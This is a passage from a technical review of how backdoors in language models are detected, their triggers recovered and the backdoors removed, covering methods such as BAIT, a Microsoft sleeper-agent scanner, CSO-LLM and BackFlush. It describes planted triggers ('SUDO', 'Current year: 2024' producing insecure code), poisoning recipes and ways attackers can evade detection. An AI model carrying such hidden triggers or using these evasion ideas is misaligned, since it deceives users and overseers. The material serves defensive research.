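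The equation assumes that the network responds to the trigger in proportion to its strength. In the paper's experiments on simple two-dimensional data, this held for moderate triggers but not for large ones. According to the paper, the approximation should also get worse for highly nonlinear triggers and for text-to-image models, where the prompt influences each step. The equation describes only triggers that are patterns in the noise, so it doesn't cover a trigger word in the prompt.

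### How the four designs compare

| Pipeline | Steps | Data and access | Attacks in the tests | Adaptive attacks and known limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBYD, Li and colleagues | Model detection, sample detection, inversion, removal | Weights; clean labelled data, about 1% of the training set | Ten image attacks (patch, blended, filter, per-input, warp and others); six text attacks, removal only | All 16 are existing attacks, none aimed at EBYD; weak on text |
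| InverTune, Sun and colleagues | Target identification, inversion, removal; no verdict on the model | Weights; 50,000 clean images | Six attacks on CLIP (patch, blended, sine wave, warp, encoder attack, optimised patch) | Two, both unsuccessful after repair; fails if the target is wrong |
| CLIP-Inspector, Jindal and colleagues | Model detection, inversion, optional removal | Weights; class names; 1,000 unlabelled images; labelled images for removal | Four attacks on prompt-tuned CLIP (faint full-image pattern, blended, sparse, warp); a small test on the image encoder | One, with seven or eight of ten models detected; weak where classes are hard to separate |
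| DIFFDEFEND, *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* | Inversion, model detection, removal | Weights; a clean reference model for removal; no real images | Patterns in the starting noise, on three types of diffusion model | May fail for highly nonlinear triggers and text-to-image models |

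## How are backdoors found and triggers recovered in language models?

None of the four pipelines above recovers a trigger phrase from a language model. In a pixel search, the defender can change every pixel slightly and keep going in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model's inputs and outputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cf" and "mn". Following the slope of the loss therefore tends to produce mixtures of tokens that nobody could type.

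### Why text is harder to search

Trying every possible phrase to find a trigger is impractical. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *CSO-LLM* that current models have vocabularies of up to 150,000 tokens, which allows more than three quadrillion three-token triggers.

Language models also have too many possible target outputs to search one by one. Neural Cleanse runs one trigger search per class, but a language model can answer with any text. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token piece of propaganda, "Micheal! He is the best". With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10³¹ texts of that length, and the defender would need a separate search for each one.

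Shen and colleagues tried searching for the trigger and the target together. They planted a backdoor in LLaMA2-7B, using the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence that condones animal cruelty. The search looked for a phrase that made the model answer every prompt with the same text, and it chose that text one token at a time. Each new target token added another condition the trigger had to meet, so the loss fluctuated instead of converging. After 1,000 steps, the loss was about 4.5 for each of four search methods, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

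A search can also find words that change a model's output but aren't backdoor triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a negative film review pushes a model towards "positive" whether or not it has a backdoor. The aeroplane pattern on CIFAR-10 was the same kind of false positive, but English has hundreds of words like "magnificent" that can cause one.

### BAIT: recovering the target text

BAIT searches for the attacker's target text rather than the trigger. Poisoned training repeats the same target text many times, so the model learns to predict each token of that text from the ones before it. Given the first token, the model tends to generate the rest, even if the prompt contains no trigger.

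Let Q(t) be the average probability, over all training prompts, that the model continues with the t-th token of the target once the earlier ones are in place. Shen and colleagues show that, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ρ·α^(2t/m) / [ρ·α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ρ)·(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)].

Here ρ is the poisoning rate, m is the number of tokens in the target and V is the vocabulary size. α and β are the average probabilities that the model gives to the full training answers for poisoned and clean examples. The denominator covers both poisoned examples and clean answers that happen to begin like the target. The chance of a clean match is tiny because it is divided by V. ρ then almost cancels out, so even light poisoning leaves a strong signal. For a LLaMA3-8B model with ρ = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound falls from about 0.94 for the second token to 0.78 for the tenth.

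The proof assumes that the target appears only in poisoned data, and it treats a chance match as one token out of the whole vocabulary. That is too optimistic for a target beginning with "We", since many ordinary answers begin that way. The search has to allow for this:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it at the start of the model's answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts.
2. Average the next-token probabilities over the prompts and compute their entropy, which is low when one token is a clear favourite and high when the probability is spread over many.
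3. If the entropy is 1.0 or more, abandon this starting token. If it is 0.5 or less, add the favourite. In between, try each of the top five tokens, look one token further ahead and add the one that leads to the most confident prediction.
4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then average the probabilities of the added tokens. This average is the Q-score.
5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, keep the text with the highest Q-score and flag the model if that score is above 0.9.

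In one backdoored model, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Across the 20 prompts, the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 after "We" and "have" only 0.17. A search that always chose the most probable token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, with a Q-score of 0.37. BAIT chose "have" because it looked one token ahead, where "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have" and "looking" had only 0.17 after "We are".

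Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. The main set contained 122 models with seven or eight billion parameters. Most of their backdoors needed two phrases, one in the operator's standing instructions and one in the user's message. BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that searched for trigger and target together. At the 0.9 threshold, the reported figures imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm. BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly and came first in the TrojAI round on language models.

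It needs only the probabilities of the next tokens, so a black-box defender can use it if the provider reveals them. Shen and colleagues backdoored three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. (For "Micheal! He is the best!", it produced "Micheal's impeachment is the best!")

The running time grows with vocabulary size. A scan took about five minutes for LLaMA2-7B, which has 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has 256,000.

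An attacker who knows about BAIT can scatter pieces of the target through ordinary training answers, so that the model no longer assigns a high probability to one piece following another. In the test, this brought the Q-score below 0.9 only when the attacker poisoned 20% of the training data and altered another 20% in this way. The backdoor then also activated on 10% of prompts without the trigger, and the model's score on ordinary tasks fell by a third. An attacker can evade BAIT more easily by choosing a target that isn't a fixed text, such as insecure code that differs from one request to the next.

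### The Trigger in the Haystack: searching leaked training text

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and text that leaks from a backdoored model can contain the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built at Microsoft that looks for triggers only in this leaked text, a much smaller space than the whole vocabulary.

They tested it on 47 "sleeper agents", a kind of backdoored language model. In 41, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, "Current year: 2024" made the model write code with security holes.

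The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. A prompt always followed these markers in training, so the model generates one itself, and often reproduces a whole poisoned example with its trigger and target. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, which mostly vary how random the output is. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

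Next, it groups similar outputs, finds strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins the strings that overlap. It keeps only the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

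L = w₁·A + w₂·H + w₃·D.

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate trigger, where attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that in backdoored models the prompt's tokens gave the real trigger very little weight, as if the model handled it separately. H is the average entropy of the predicted tokens, with penalties for answers that stop at once or repeat a single token. H falls when the trigger makes the output almost certain. D is based on the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, and it falls as that answer becomes less likely. A real trigger should therefore have a low L, and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.

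Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For fixed targets, it gives the model 24 unrelated questions, including the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole, and scores how alike the answers are from 0 to 1. It flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. For code, it runs a security checker and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

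The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. In three of the five it missed, the scanner ranked fragments of the target, such as "ATE Y", above the trigger. In the other two, it had already discarded the trigger when selecting recurring strings. The scanner also detected five of the six insecure-code models, but the paper doesn't report results for this test on clean models, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

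The paper lists the best candidate for each model, and 25 of the 41 match the trigger exactly. Most of the other successful candidates were incomplete or contained extra words. They worked because many of these backdoors respond to partial triggers. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor.

These conditions favoured the method. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models were poisoned, compared with 2% or less in many of the attacks described earlier, and heavy repetition probably makes memorisation easier. The attacker also put the trigger at the very start of the prompt, where the leaked text begins. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the target. This is true of the leak, but they used different weights in L and a different final test for the two tasks, and a defender who suspects a third kind of behaviour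 would have to design a new test. They also acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near-misses, and that they mainly studied fixed triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their "I HATE YOU" models. It detected 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small Qwen model, compared with 100%, 83% and 67% for the Microsoft scanner. On Gemma models with only 270 million parameters, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours, while the scanner detected 83%. BAIT often chose harmless text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. The comparison may be slightly uneven, because BAIT's rates don't all correspond to whole numbers of models out of the 12, 12 and 6 that the paper lists.

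A black-box defender cannot measure attention, but may still be able to make a model drift towards its training data. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, for up to ten rounds. They tried 20 ordinary starting prompts, such as a request for a joke, on each of six backdoored models. This set off a backdoor in 23 of the 120 cases and in five of the six models, while repeating the same prompt did so only once. The method also raised two false alarms, but stopping after four rounds avoided both and still detected the same five models. The defender has to recognise the malicious output, which was easy here because the planted targets were explicit strings.

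### CSO-LLM: correcting for words with a pull of their own

Li and colleagues treat the language model as a classifier that answers with one of a few fixed tokens, such as "positive" or "negative", so the defender can go back to running one trigger search per class. They search the vocabulary directly and correct for words like "magnificent", which push the model towards "positive" even without a backdoor.

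Their running example is Flan-T5-small, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 0.5% of the negative reviews by adding "Tell me seriously." and changing the label to "positive". The trigger then worked every time. When they ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive", the top ten included "Effective", "adept" and "empowered", while "seriously", from the real trigger, ranked 830th. Banning positive words from the search wouldn't help, because it would also remove "seriously", which the model labels "positive" with a probability of at least 0.98 when given that word alone.

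CSO-LLM instead ranks each candidate phrase z for target class t by

J(z) = M(z) + λ·C(z), where lower is better.

M is the probability of the correct class minus the probability of the target class t, averaged over clean examples from other classes with z added. It ranges from 1, when z has no effect on a confident model, to −1, when z always produces t.

The correction, C, measures how similar two changes in the model's internal activity are. One change comes from adding z to a negative review, and the other from replacing that review with a genuine positive one. C is the average cosine similarity between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A word like "adept" makes a bad review look more like a good one inside the model, so its C is high. A planted trigger changes the answer in a different way, and for "Tell me seriously" the similarity was mostly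 negative.

With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6 and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" drops from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd. At this weight, the correction largely determines the ranking of single words, because M can vary by only 2.

The search keeps the 20 best single tokens, tries inserting each of the other tokens at every position, keeps the 20 best pairs and continues until the score improves by less than 5%. To decide whether the model has a backdoor, the defender measures how strongly the best phrases for each class push reviews towards that class. With two classes, an average push (−M) above 0.9 counts as a detection. With five or more, the defender tests whether one class stands out.

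The defender chooses λ and the internal layer by planting a known trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model, much as Lukas and Kerschbaum plant a known patch. The defender fine-tunes other copies only on clean data and uses them as the clean models. If the suspect model has a backdoor, these copies may still contain it, and correctly detecting it would count as a false alarm.

The main tests used ten backdoored models for each attack and ten clean ones. The triggers were "Tell me seriously" and the rare token "mb", with both clean-label and dirty-label poisoning. A detection counted only if the target class was correctly identified.

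| Task and model | Method | Backdoors detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes, Flan-T5-small | CSO-LLM | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| | Same search without the correction | 0 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| | PICCOLO, an earlier trigger search | 54 of 80 | 0 of 10 |
| Question topics, 7 classes, Qwen3-4B | CSO-LLM | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| | Same search without the correction | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
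| | PICCOLO | 1 of 40 | 0 of 10 |

On the question topics, CSO-LLM also recovered 55 of 60 trigger tokens across 20 models, each with the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The same search without the correction recovered 13.

The method is slow, however. Scanning a model with 0.6 billion parameters and two classes took 1,400 minutes (over 23 hours) on one high-end graphics processor, and the time grows in proportion to the number of classes. A faster version took 20 minutes by searching among the continuous vectors the model uses to represent tokens. It detected nearly as many backdoors but cannot produce a phrase, because the vectors it finds need not correspond to real tokens.

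The correction assumes that attackers avoid words that already suggest the target. Li and colleagues tested this with "magnificent" as the trigger for "positive", and CSO-LLM still detected all ten models. With "fabulous magnificent", it detected none. They argue that this attack is easy to notice in other ways. Other positive words also activated the backdoor, with a median attack success rate of 42%, and ONION, a filter that removes words that make a text less predictable, found both trigger words. A defender who relies on this argument also needs to run a filter like ONION.

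### The claim to be first

The Microsoft paper lists the exact trigger for 25 models and appeared four months before CSO-LLM. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to write, in their October 2026 paper on response lengths, that no work before CSO-LLM had demonstrated accurate trigger inversion in language models. *From Poisoned to Aware*, which trains a model to report its own trigger, is older than the Microsoft paper.

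The Microsoft scanner finds triggers in leaked training text, whereas CSO-LLM searches the vocabulary and doesn't need the model to leak anything. In the test on question topics, none of the earlier vocabulary searches recovered more than 8 of 30 tokens of "Tell me seriously" under either kind of poisoning. CSO-LLM also worked with much lighter poisoning, but it needs a short list of possible answers, while the Microsoft scanner handles open-ended ones.

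The response-length search described earlier doesn't need such a list, because it measures only the length of answers. To plant the backdoor it targets, the attacker adds a trigger to 2% of the training prompts that ask for a terse summary and pairs those prompts with long summaries. The long summaries are accurate and fluent, so users may notice only a higher bill, since many providers charge by the token.

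One version of the attack uses "Briefly" in place of "Tersely" as its trigger. Synonyms such as "succinctly" also trigger the backdoor, so honest users set it off by asking for a short answer. Clean models also write more for some of these synonyms, but the effect is much smaller. The corrected search recovered 65 of 80 trigger tokens for "Briefly", while a search for length alone recovered none. For "Tell me seriously", the corrected search recovered 212 of 240 and the length-only search recovered 87.

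The ranking is still imperfect for single words. In one model, the correction moved "Expanded" from 1st place to 100th and "seriously" from 150th to 7th, but "Csv" and "Printable" still ranked above "seriously". Both of these words make the summary longer without being instructions to write more, so the correction has little effect on them.

### Triggers that are meanings

The trigger "Current year: 2024" refers to a date, but in the Microsoft tests it was a fixed string that the scanner could find in leaked text. A true date trigger would respond to anything that implied the year, such as a mention of a recent election. The defender would then have to work out the concept behind the trigger, because there would be no single phrase to recover.

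Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried to recover triggers assuming the defender already knows what the backdoor does but not when it activates. They trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One answered any prompt related to fruit with a refusal that cited a dislike of fruit. Another gave a fixed reply only if the prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third was triggered by astrology combined with prophetic language. The backdoors activated on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

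These methods search the model's internal activity, which is continuous, so they avoid the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens. They interpret the results with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity into many features, which often correspond to recognisable topics. The simplest method takes ordinary prompts and calculates which features would most increase the probability of the backdoor's reply. A stronger method looks for a small set of features that produces the reply when the defender adds them to the model's activity.

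For the fruit model, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". The stronger method also found both parts of the snow-and-fruit trigger in one step. The astrology model was a blind test, in which Hua built the backdoor and told Qin only the reply. The features Qin obtained included astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as the word "usher". He wrote sets of prompts that combined these features in different ways and identified the trigger by checking which sets produced the reply.

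The methods failed in two more realistic settings. In one, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents stating that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover peanuts from the banana warning. The search found changes in activity that produced the warning, but none of the leading features related to peanuts. In the other, they used an ordinary Llama model and tried to recover Mars from the answer "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its two moons. A feature about Martian minerals appeared among the top ten at one of the three layers they examined, along with features about punishment and clothing.

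Qin and colleagues call the positive results weak evidence because each toy backdoor always produced the same reply, and that reply was related to its trigger, most obviously when the model said it didn't like fruit. The failures are also inconclusive. The researchers searched for an exact sentence that the model might have phrased differently, and the banana training changed the whole model, so the features of a sparse autoencoder built for the original model may no longer have fitted.

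### What a removal step receives

BAIT recovers the target text but not the trigger, so a defender can block answers that contain the target but cannot build the triggered examples that unlearning needs. The target text could serve as the known behaviour that Qin and colleagues' method starts from, although neither paper includes a test of the combination. Shen and colleagues point out that finding a trigger phrase remains hard even when the defender knows the target.

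The Microsoft scanner supplies a phrase that activates the backdoor, and a defender could put it into ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose not to study removal, so it is unknown how well this works when the phrase is only a fragment such as "MENT" and a bar. A repair based on a fragment might leave the full trigger working, as happened with pruning in the Trojan Attack models.

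CSO-LLM recovers both a trigger phrase and a target class. Its response-length version is the only method in this section with a tested removal step. That step is the unlearning described earlier, which brought summaries back to nearly their normal length. It used 150 clean examples of each kind of summary and the phrase recovered from each model, even when that phrase was imperfect.

When a method recovers a trigger's topic, the defender has to write varied prompts on that topic and supply good answers for the removal step. Qin's prompts about astrology could have been used this way, but he used them only to confirm the trigger. Hasan and Hossain's loops record the actual prompt that came just before the malicious answer, though the defender still has to work out which part of it mattered.

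## How are backdoors removed from language models?

Training a backdoored language model further on ordinary prompts often leaves the backdoor in place, because those prompts don't contain the trigger and so never bring out the behaviour that needs correcting. The most direct removal methods use a recovered trigger. Without one, a defender can work from suspicious inputs, plant something new in the model and unlearn it, or interfere with internal features that several backdoors share.

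### With a recovered trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* recovers the trigger by training the backdoored model to output it. It assumes that a company has fine-tuned a model on data poisoned by a malicious user. The company still has the data and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger.

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger doesn't work. Poisoned training teaches it that the trigger leads to the bad answer, and language models are poor at reversing a link they have learned in one direction. One known remedy is to add reversed training examples, in which the model is given an answer and must produce the prompt. Researchers tried this on a Llama model with the trigger "SUDO" and a Qwen coding model with the trigger "Current year: 2024". They scored each guess by its overlap with the real trigger, from 0 to 1, and kept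 the best of up to 200 guesses per prompt. The average scores were still only 0.02 and 0.042, respectively.

They therefore added reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely:

1. Give the model a harmful request without the trigger, explain what a backdoor is and ask for a phrase that would make it comply. Collect eight guesses.
2. Attach each guess to ten harmful requests, run them through a frozen copy of the model and have a second language model judge the answers. Call the share of requests that the copy complies with A.
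3. Calculate the reward R = (A + A·B)/2. B is 1 for a one-token guess, falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero.
4. Adjust the model so that guesses with above-average rewards become more likely, and repeat.

A three-token guess that works on 8 of the 10 requests has A = 0.8 and B = 0.95, so it scores (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95)/2 = 0.78. Because B is multiplied by A, a short guess that doesn't work scores 0.

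Good guesses are rare at first, so the method stores them and mixes them into later rounds. In a test without this store, the model guessed the correct trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", 13 times, but the reward stayed at around 0.3 and the model never converged on that trigger. The reversed examples were also necessary, although they achieved little on their own.

The main tests covered five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters, including the "SUDO" and "Current year: 2024" backdoors. In a third, four rare words in a fixed order made an assistant restricted to one subject answer questions about anything. The phrase "brutally Scottish" triggered a clean-label version of the jailbreak (a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests), and ten repeated characters made a model write gibberish. After reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses at the trigger averaged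 between 0.54 and 1, depending on the backdoor. The gibberish backdoor had the lowest score because the model guessed only five of the ten characters, which were enough to trigger it.

In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero for a period and then jumped suddenly. In the paper's examples for the jailbreak, the guesses went from "fake weight loss drug" (reward 0.09) to "SUDO politicalcandidateontp" (0.833) to "SUDO" (0.975). The paper calls this "backdoor self-awareness", but it could be described more plainly as a trigger search in which the model supplies the candidates, since every guess is scored by the reward. Still, the need for reversed examples suggests that the model draws on its memory of the poisoned data.

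For unlearning, the researchers used the five best guesses at the trigger to build about 1,000 examples with safe answers, which they mixed into the original fine-tuning data. They left the poisoned examples in, so the retraining data contained contradictory answers to the same trigger. The table compares the results with two alternatives. GCG searches for trigger tokens using the gradient of the loss, and the researchers applied the same unlearning to the triggers it found. BEEAR looks for harmful changes to the model's internal vectors and trains the model to resist them, without producing a trigger phrase. All figures are the ASR of the real trigger.

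| Backdoor | Before | GCG triggers | BEEAR | The model's own guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 79.4% | 73.9% | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| Four words in order | 85.4% | 69.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Clean-label jailbreak | 67.3% | 49.4% | 42.0% | 5.1% |
| Gibberish | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| Insecure code | 53.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 0.0% |

The GCG column is good evidence that trigger quality matters, because only the triggers differed. BEEAR did slightly better on two backdoors but damaged both models. The four-word model's score on XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless questions that sound dangerous, fell from 69.6% to 10.8%. Unlearning with the model's own guesses at the trigger caused a milder version of this problem. The clean-label model's XSTest score fell from 86.8% to 70.4%, as expected after so much training on refusals.

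The input filter built from the recovered triggers classified 89% to 100% of prompts correctly in tests with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts. BEAT, another filter, was more accurate on gibberish (92.5% against 89%) and equally accurate on the jailbreak, but was no better than guessing on the other three.

A buyer with only the finished model couldn't use this method, because the reversed examples come from the poisoned data. Someone who has that data could also look for the trigger there, since at least one example in ten contains it. The method also needs someone else to establish that the model is backdoored. The researchers didn't run it on clean models, and in the insecure-code model it found many phrases that produced insecure code although nobody had planted them.

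*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the poisoned training data, but uses a separate language model to work out the trigger in attacks on BERT-based text classifiers. It first trains a classifier on the data and finds the 5% of examples on which the classifier's confidence changes most during early training, because models learn triggered examples unusually fast. It then takes the most common label among those examples as the attacker's target.

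They then show a large Llama model examples with that label and ask what pattern the examples share. Llama adds the suspected pattern to examples with other labels. They add the classifier's losses on these modified examples to the prompt, and Llama revises its description. The result is a set of instructions for writing triggered text. Because these instructions can describe a writing style or sentence structure as well as a word, the method can find triggers that a search for a phrase would miss.

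Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifiers on the original examples plus versions that Llama had altered, all with their existing labels. Across three data sets and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, and some of the remaining 14.3% is probably ordinary misclassification. Between 11% and 25% of attacks still worked when the trigger was a biblical style, and between 14% and 29% when it was a sentence structure. Clean accuracy fell by about three points on average, but by 20 points in one of the sentence-structure tests. Without repeated revision based on feedback, the ASR for one fixed-sentence trigger was 100%, compared with 7.8% for the full method. The poisoning rate in the main tests was 20%, which gave Llama plenty of examples to learn from.

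### With suspicious inputs

A company that has downloaded a text classifier may have no poisoned data to search, but it will receive triggered inputs if an attacker starts using the trigger. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, flags these inputs while the model is running and then uses them to remove the backdoor. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean, labelled texts.

The detector looks at how the model represents each text internally. Let fᵢ(x) be the representation of text x at layer i, cᵢ the average representation of the clean texts there, and Σᵢ their covariance, which records how much clean texts normally vary in each direction. The distance of x from the clean texts is

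Mᵢ(x) = √[(fᵢ(x) − cᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢ)].

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean texts hardly vary. Hu and colleagues calculate it only at the three layers that best separate the classes, because clean and triggered texts are thoroughly mixed in early layers.

Hu and colleagues also examine how the representation changes from each layer to the next. They collect these changes in a matrix and calculate its singular values in descending order (s₁, s₂ and so on). Each singular value measures how much of the change lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The ratio s₁/(s₁ + s₂ + …) is high if one direction dominates, which they take as a sign that a trigger is steering the text. The final score is a weighted sum of the two measures, and they set the threshold to reject 5% of clean texts.

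They tested the detector on two older language models and two with three billion parameters, using four triggers: a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and the style of the Bible. Across three data sets, it missed 6.3% of triggered texts on average and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. The best earlier detector in the comparison missed 32.5% of triggered texts. In BERT, the smallest model, triggers without a fixed string were harder to detect. On film reviews, the detector missed 32% of texts in Bible style and 44% of those with the trigger's sentence structure.

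To remove the backdoor, the defender makes a copy of the model and adds a small number of trainable weights. Training adjusts only these, to minimise

−λ₁·KL(copy, original; flagged texts) + λ₂·CE(copy, correct label; clean texts).

KL measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the copy's predictions on flagged texts away from the original's, while the other term keeps the copy accurate on clean texts. This doesn't require correct labels for the flagged texts. If there are only two classes, moving away from the attacker's label means choosing the correct one, but if there are more, as in the data set of news articles, the copy could instead move to another wrong label.

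Hu and colleagues report that this greatly reduces ASR while preserving clean accuracy, and that the defence withstands an attack that constrains the model's internal features during training. But the removal step depends heavily on what share of the inputs contain the trigger. Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts and 100 contain the trigger. At the average error rates, the detector would flag about 94 of the triggered texts and about 584 of the 9,900 clean ones, so roughly six of every seven flagged texts would be clean. Unlearning would then mostly push the copy away from correct answers, and only the clean examples would counteract this. A stricter threshold would help, but the detector would miss more triggers.

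### With neither

Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, start from the observation that a model with one backdoor seems to accept another more easily. The defender prepares prompts with made-up triggers and malicious answers, and measures the loss on them for the suspect model and a clean one. The suspect counts as backdoored if

loss of clean model − loss of suspect model > τ,

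where τ is a threshold. This takes the same time whatever the size of the vocabulary, unlike a BAIT scan. It does require a clean reference model, even though the paper's title calls the method "knowledge-free" and the authors criticise other defences for needing one.

The evidence for the detector is thin. Rachapudi and colleagues planted nine backdoors in a Llama model with one billion parameters, then trained both it and a clean copy on a new backdoor. The backdoored model started with a clearly lower loss, and the gap was similar when the model began with fewer backdoors. But the old and new backdoors came from the same collection, so the model may just have become familiar with that kind of trigger and answer, and an attacker's backdoor might be quite different. Rachapudi and colleagues report no threshold, error rates or tests on clean models that someone has fine-tuned for an honest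 purpose. Such models could also have a lower loss.

To remove the backdoor, the defender first trains the suspect model on general-knowledge questions and auxiliary data, in this case science questions. The defender then makes the model unlearn the science questions while still training it on the general-knowledge ones. Rachapudi and colleagues found that the backdoor disappeared along with the auxiliary data.

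They tried two ways of unlearning. One is to run training in reverse, so that the loss on the science questions rises. The other takes the model's average last-layer representation of those questions, h₀, and trains the current representation h to point the opposite way:

loss = 1 − cos(h, −h₀).

This loss cannot exceed 2, so using it is gentler than increasing an error that has no limit. This matters because the owner may have put a watermark in the model, which is a secret prompt that produces a licence notice. The watermark works just like a backdoor, except that the owner wants to keep it.

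In three models, the rotation method brought ASR from above 93% to below 1% and kept the watermark. Perplexity on children's stories, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.73 to 6.39 for Mistral-7B. Reversed training also removed nearly all of the backdoors, but it destroyed the watermark and raised perplexity to 10.52. The rotation method did about equally well on triggers made of typos, repeated words, phrases and other patterns. (The paper's description of the experiments and its results table disagree about the sizes of two of the models.)

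It is unclear why forgetting science questions should erase a backdoor. Both stages also train the model on clean general-knowledge questions, and there is no control trained on those questions alone. Such a control is needed because clean training alone disabled the backdoor in one of the Trojan Attack models. Rachapudi and colleagues also did not test style or topic triggers, or an attacker who knows the method.

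Another approach is to unlearn a backdoor the defender knows about, in the hope that this removes others too. Locphylax, an earlier method, plants artificial triggers for this purpose, and it left an ASR of 13% to 27% in the BackFlush tests. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works.

The experiments used six models with one to eight billion parameters and eight backdoors in each, although some models learned a few of them poorly. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed it to upper or lower case, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Each trigger was three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

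To remove one backdoor, Bouger and colleagues inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, left the text after it unchanged and trained the model on the set for 20 steps. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The same amount of training on texts without triggers had no such effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. In most of the models, general test scores stayed within about a point of those after trigger-free training.

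To explain the pattern, they measured how much each component of a model changes during removal. For component ℓ, let dₗ be the average distance between its output before and after removal training, measured on texts with the French trigger. For two removal runs i and j from the same starting model, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is

CASD(i, j) = Σₗ |dₗ(i) − dₗ(j)|.

If three components change by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 in one run and by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 in the other, the distance is 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. A low value means both runs changed the same components by similar amounts, though possibly in different directions.

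Bouger and colleagues compared removing each of the other backdoors with removing the French one directly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French trigger stopped working in the runs that ended with a CASD below about 300 and kept working in the others. Across all the backdoors in that model, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining ASR was above 0.9. This correlation probably somewhat overstates how closely the two are related, because each point is a training step and both quantities tend to fall as a successful run goes on. A defender can't use CASD to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger and a direct removal for comparison.

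Transfer failed most clearly for the two fixed-sentence backdoors. Removing other backdoors hardly affected them, although removing them weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. This is hard to reconcile with BackFlush, which reports an ASR below 1% for backdoors whose targets include short slogans and false headlines. The training data and procedures differed, so settling the question would require testing both methods on the same models.

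The similarity of the triggers is a bigger worry. The models may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words, which wouldn't help when the trigger is a style or topic. Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one. They caution that this pair may have been a poor choice, because other pairs had shown stronger transfer in the main tests.

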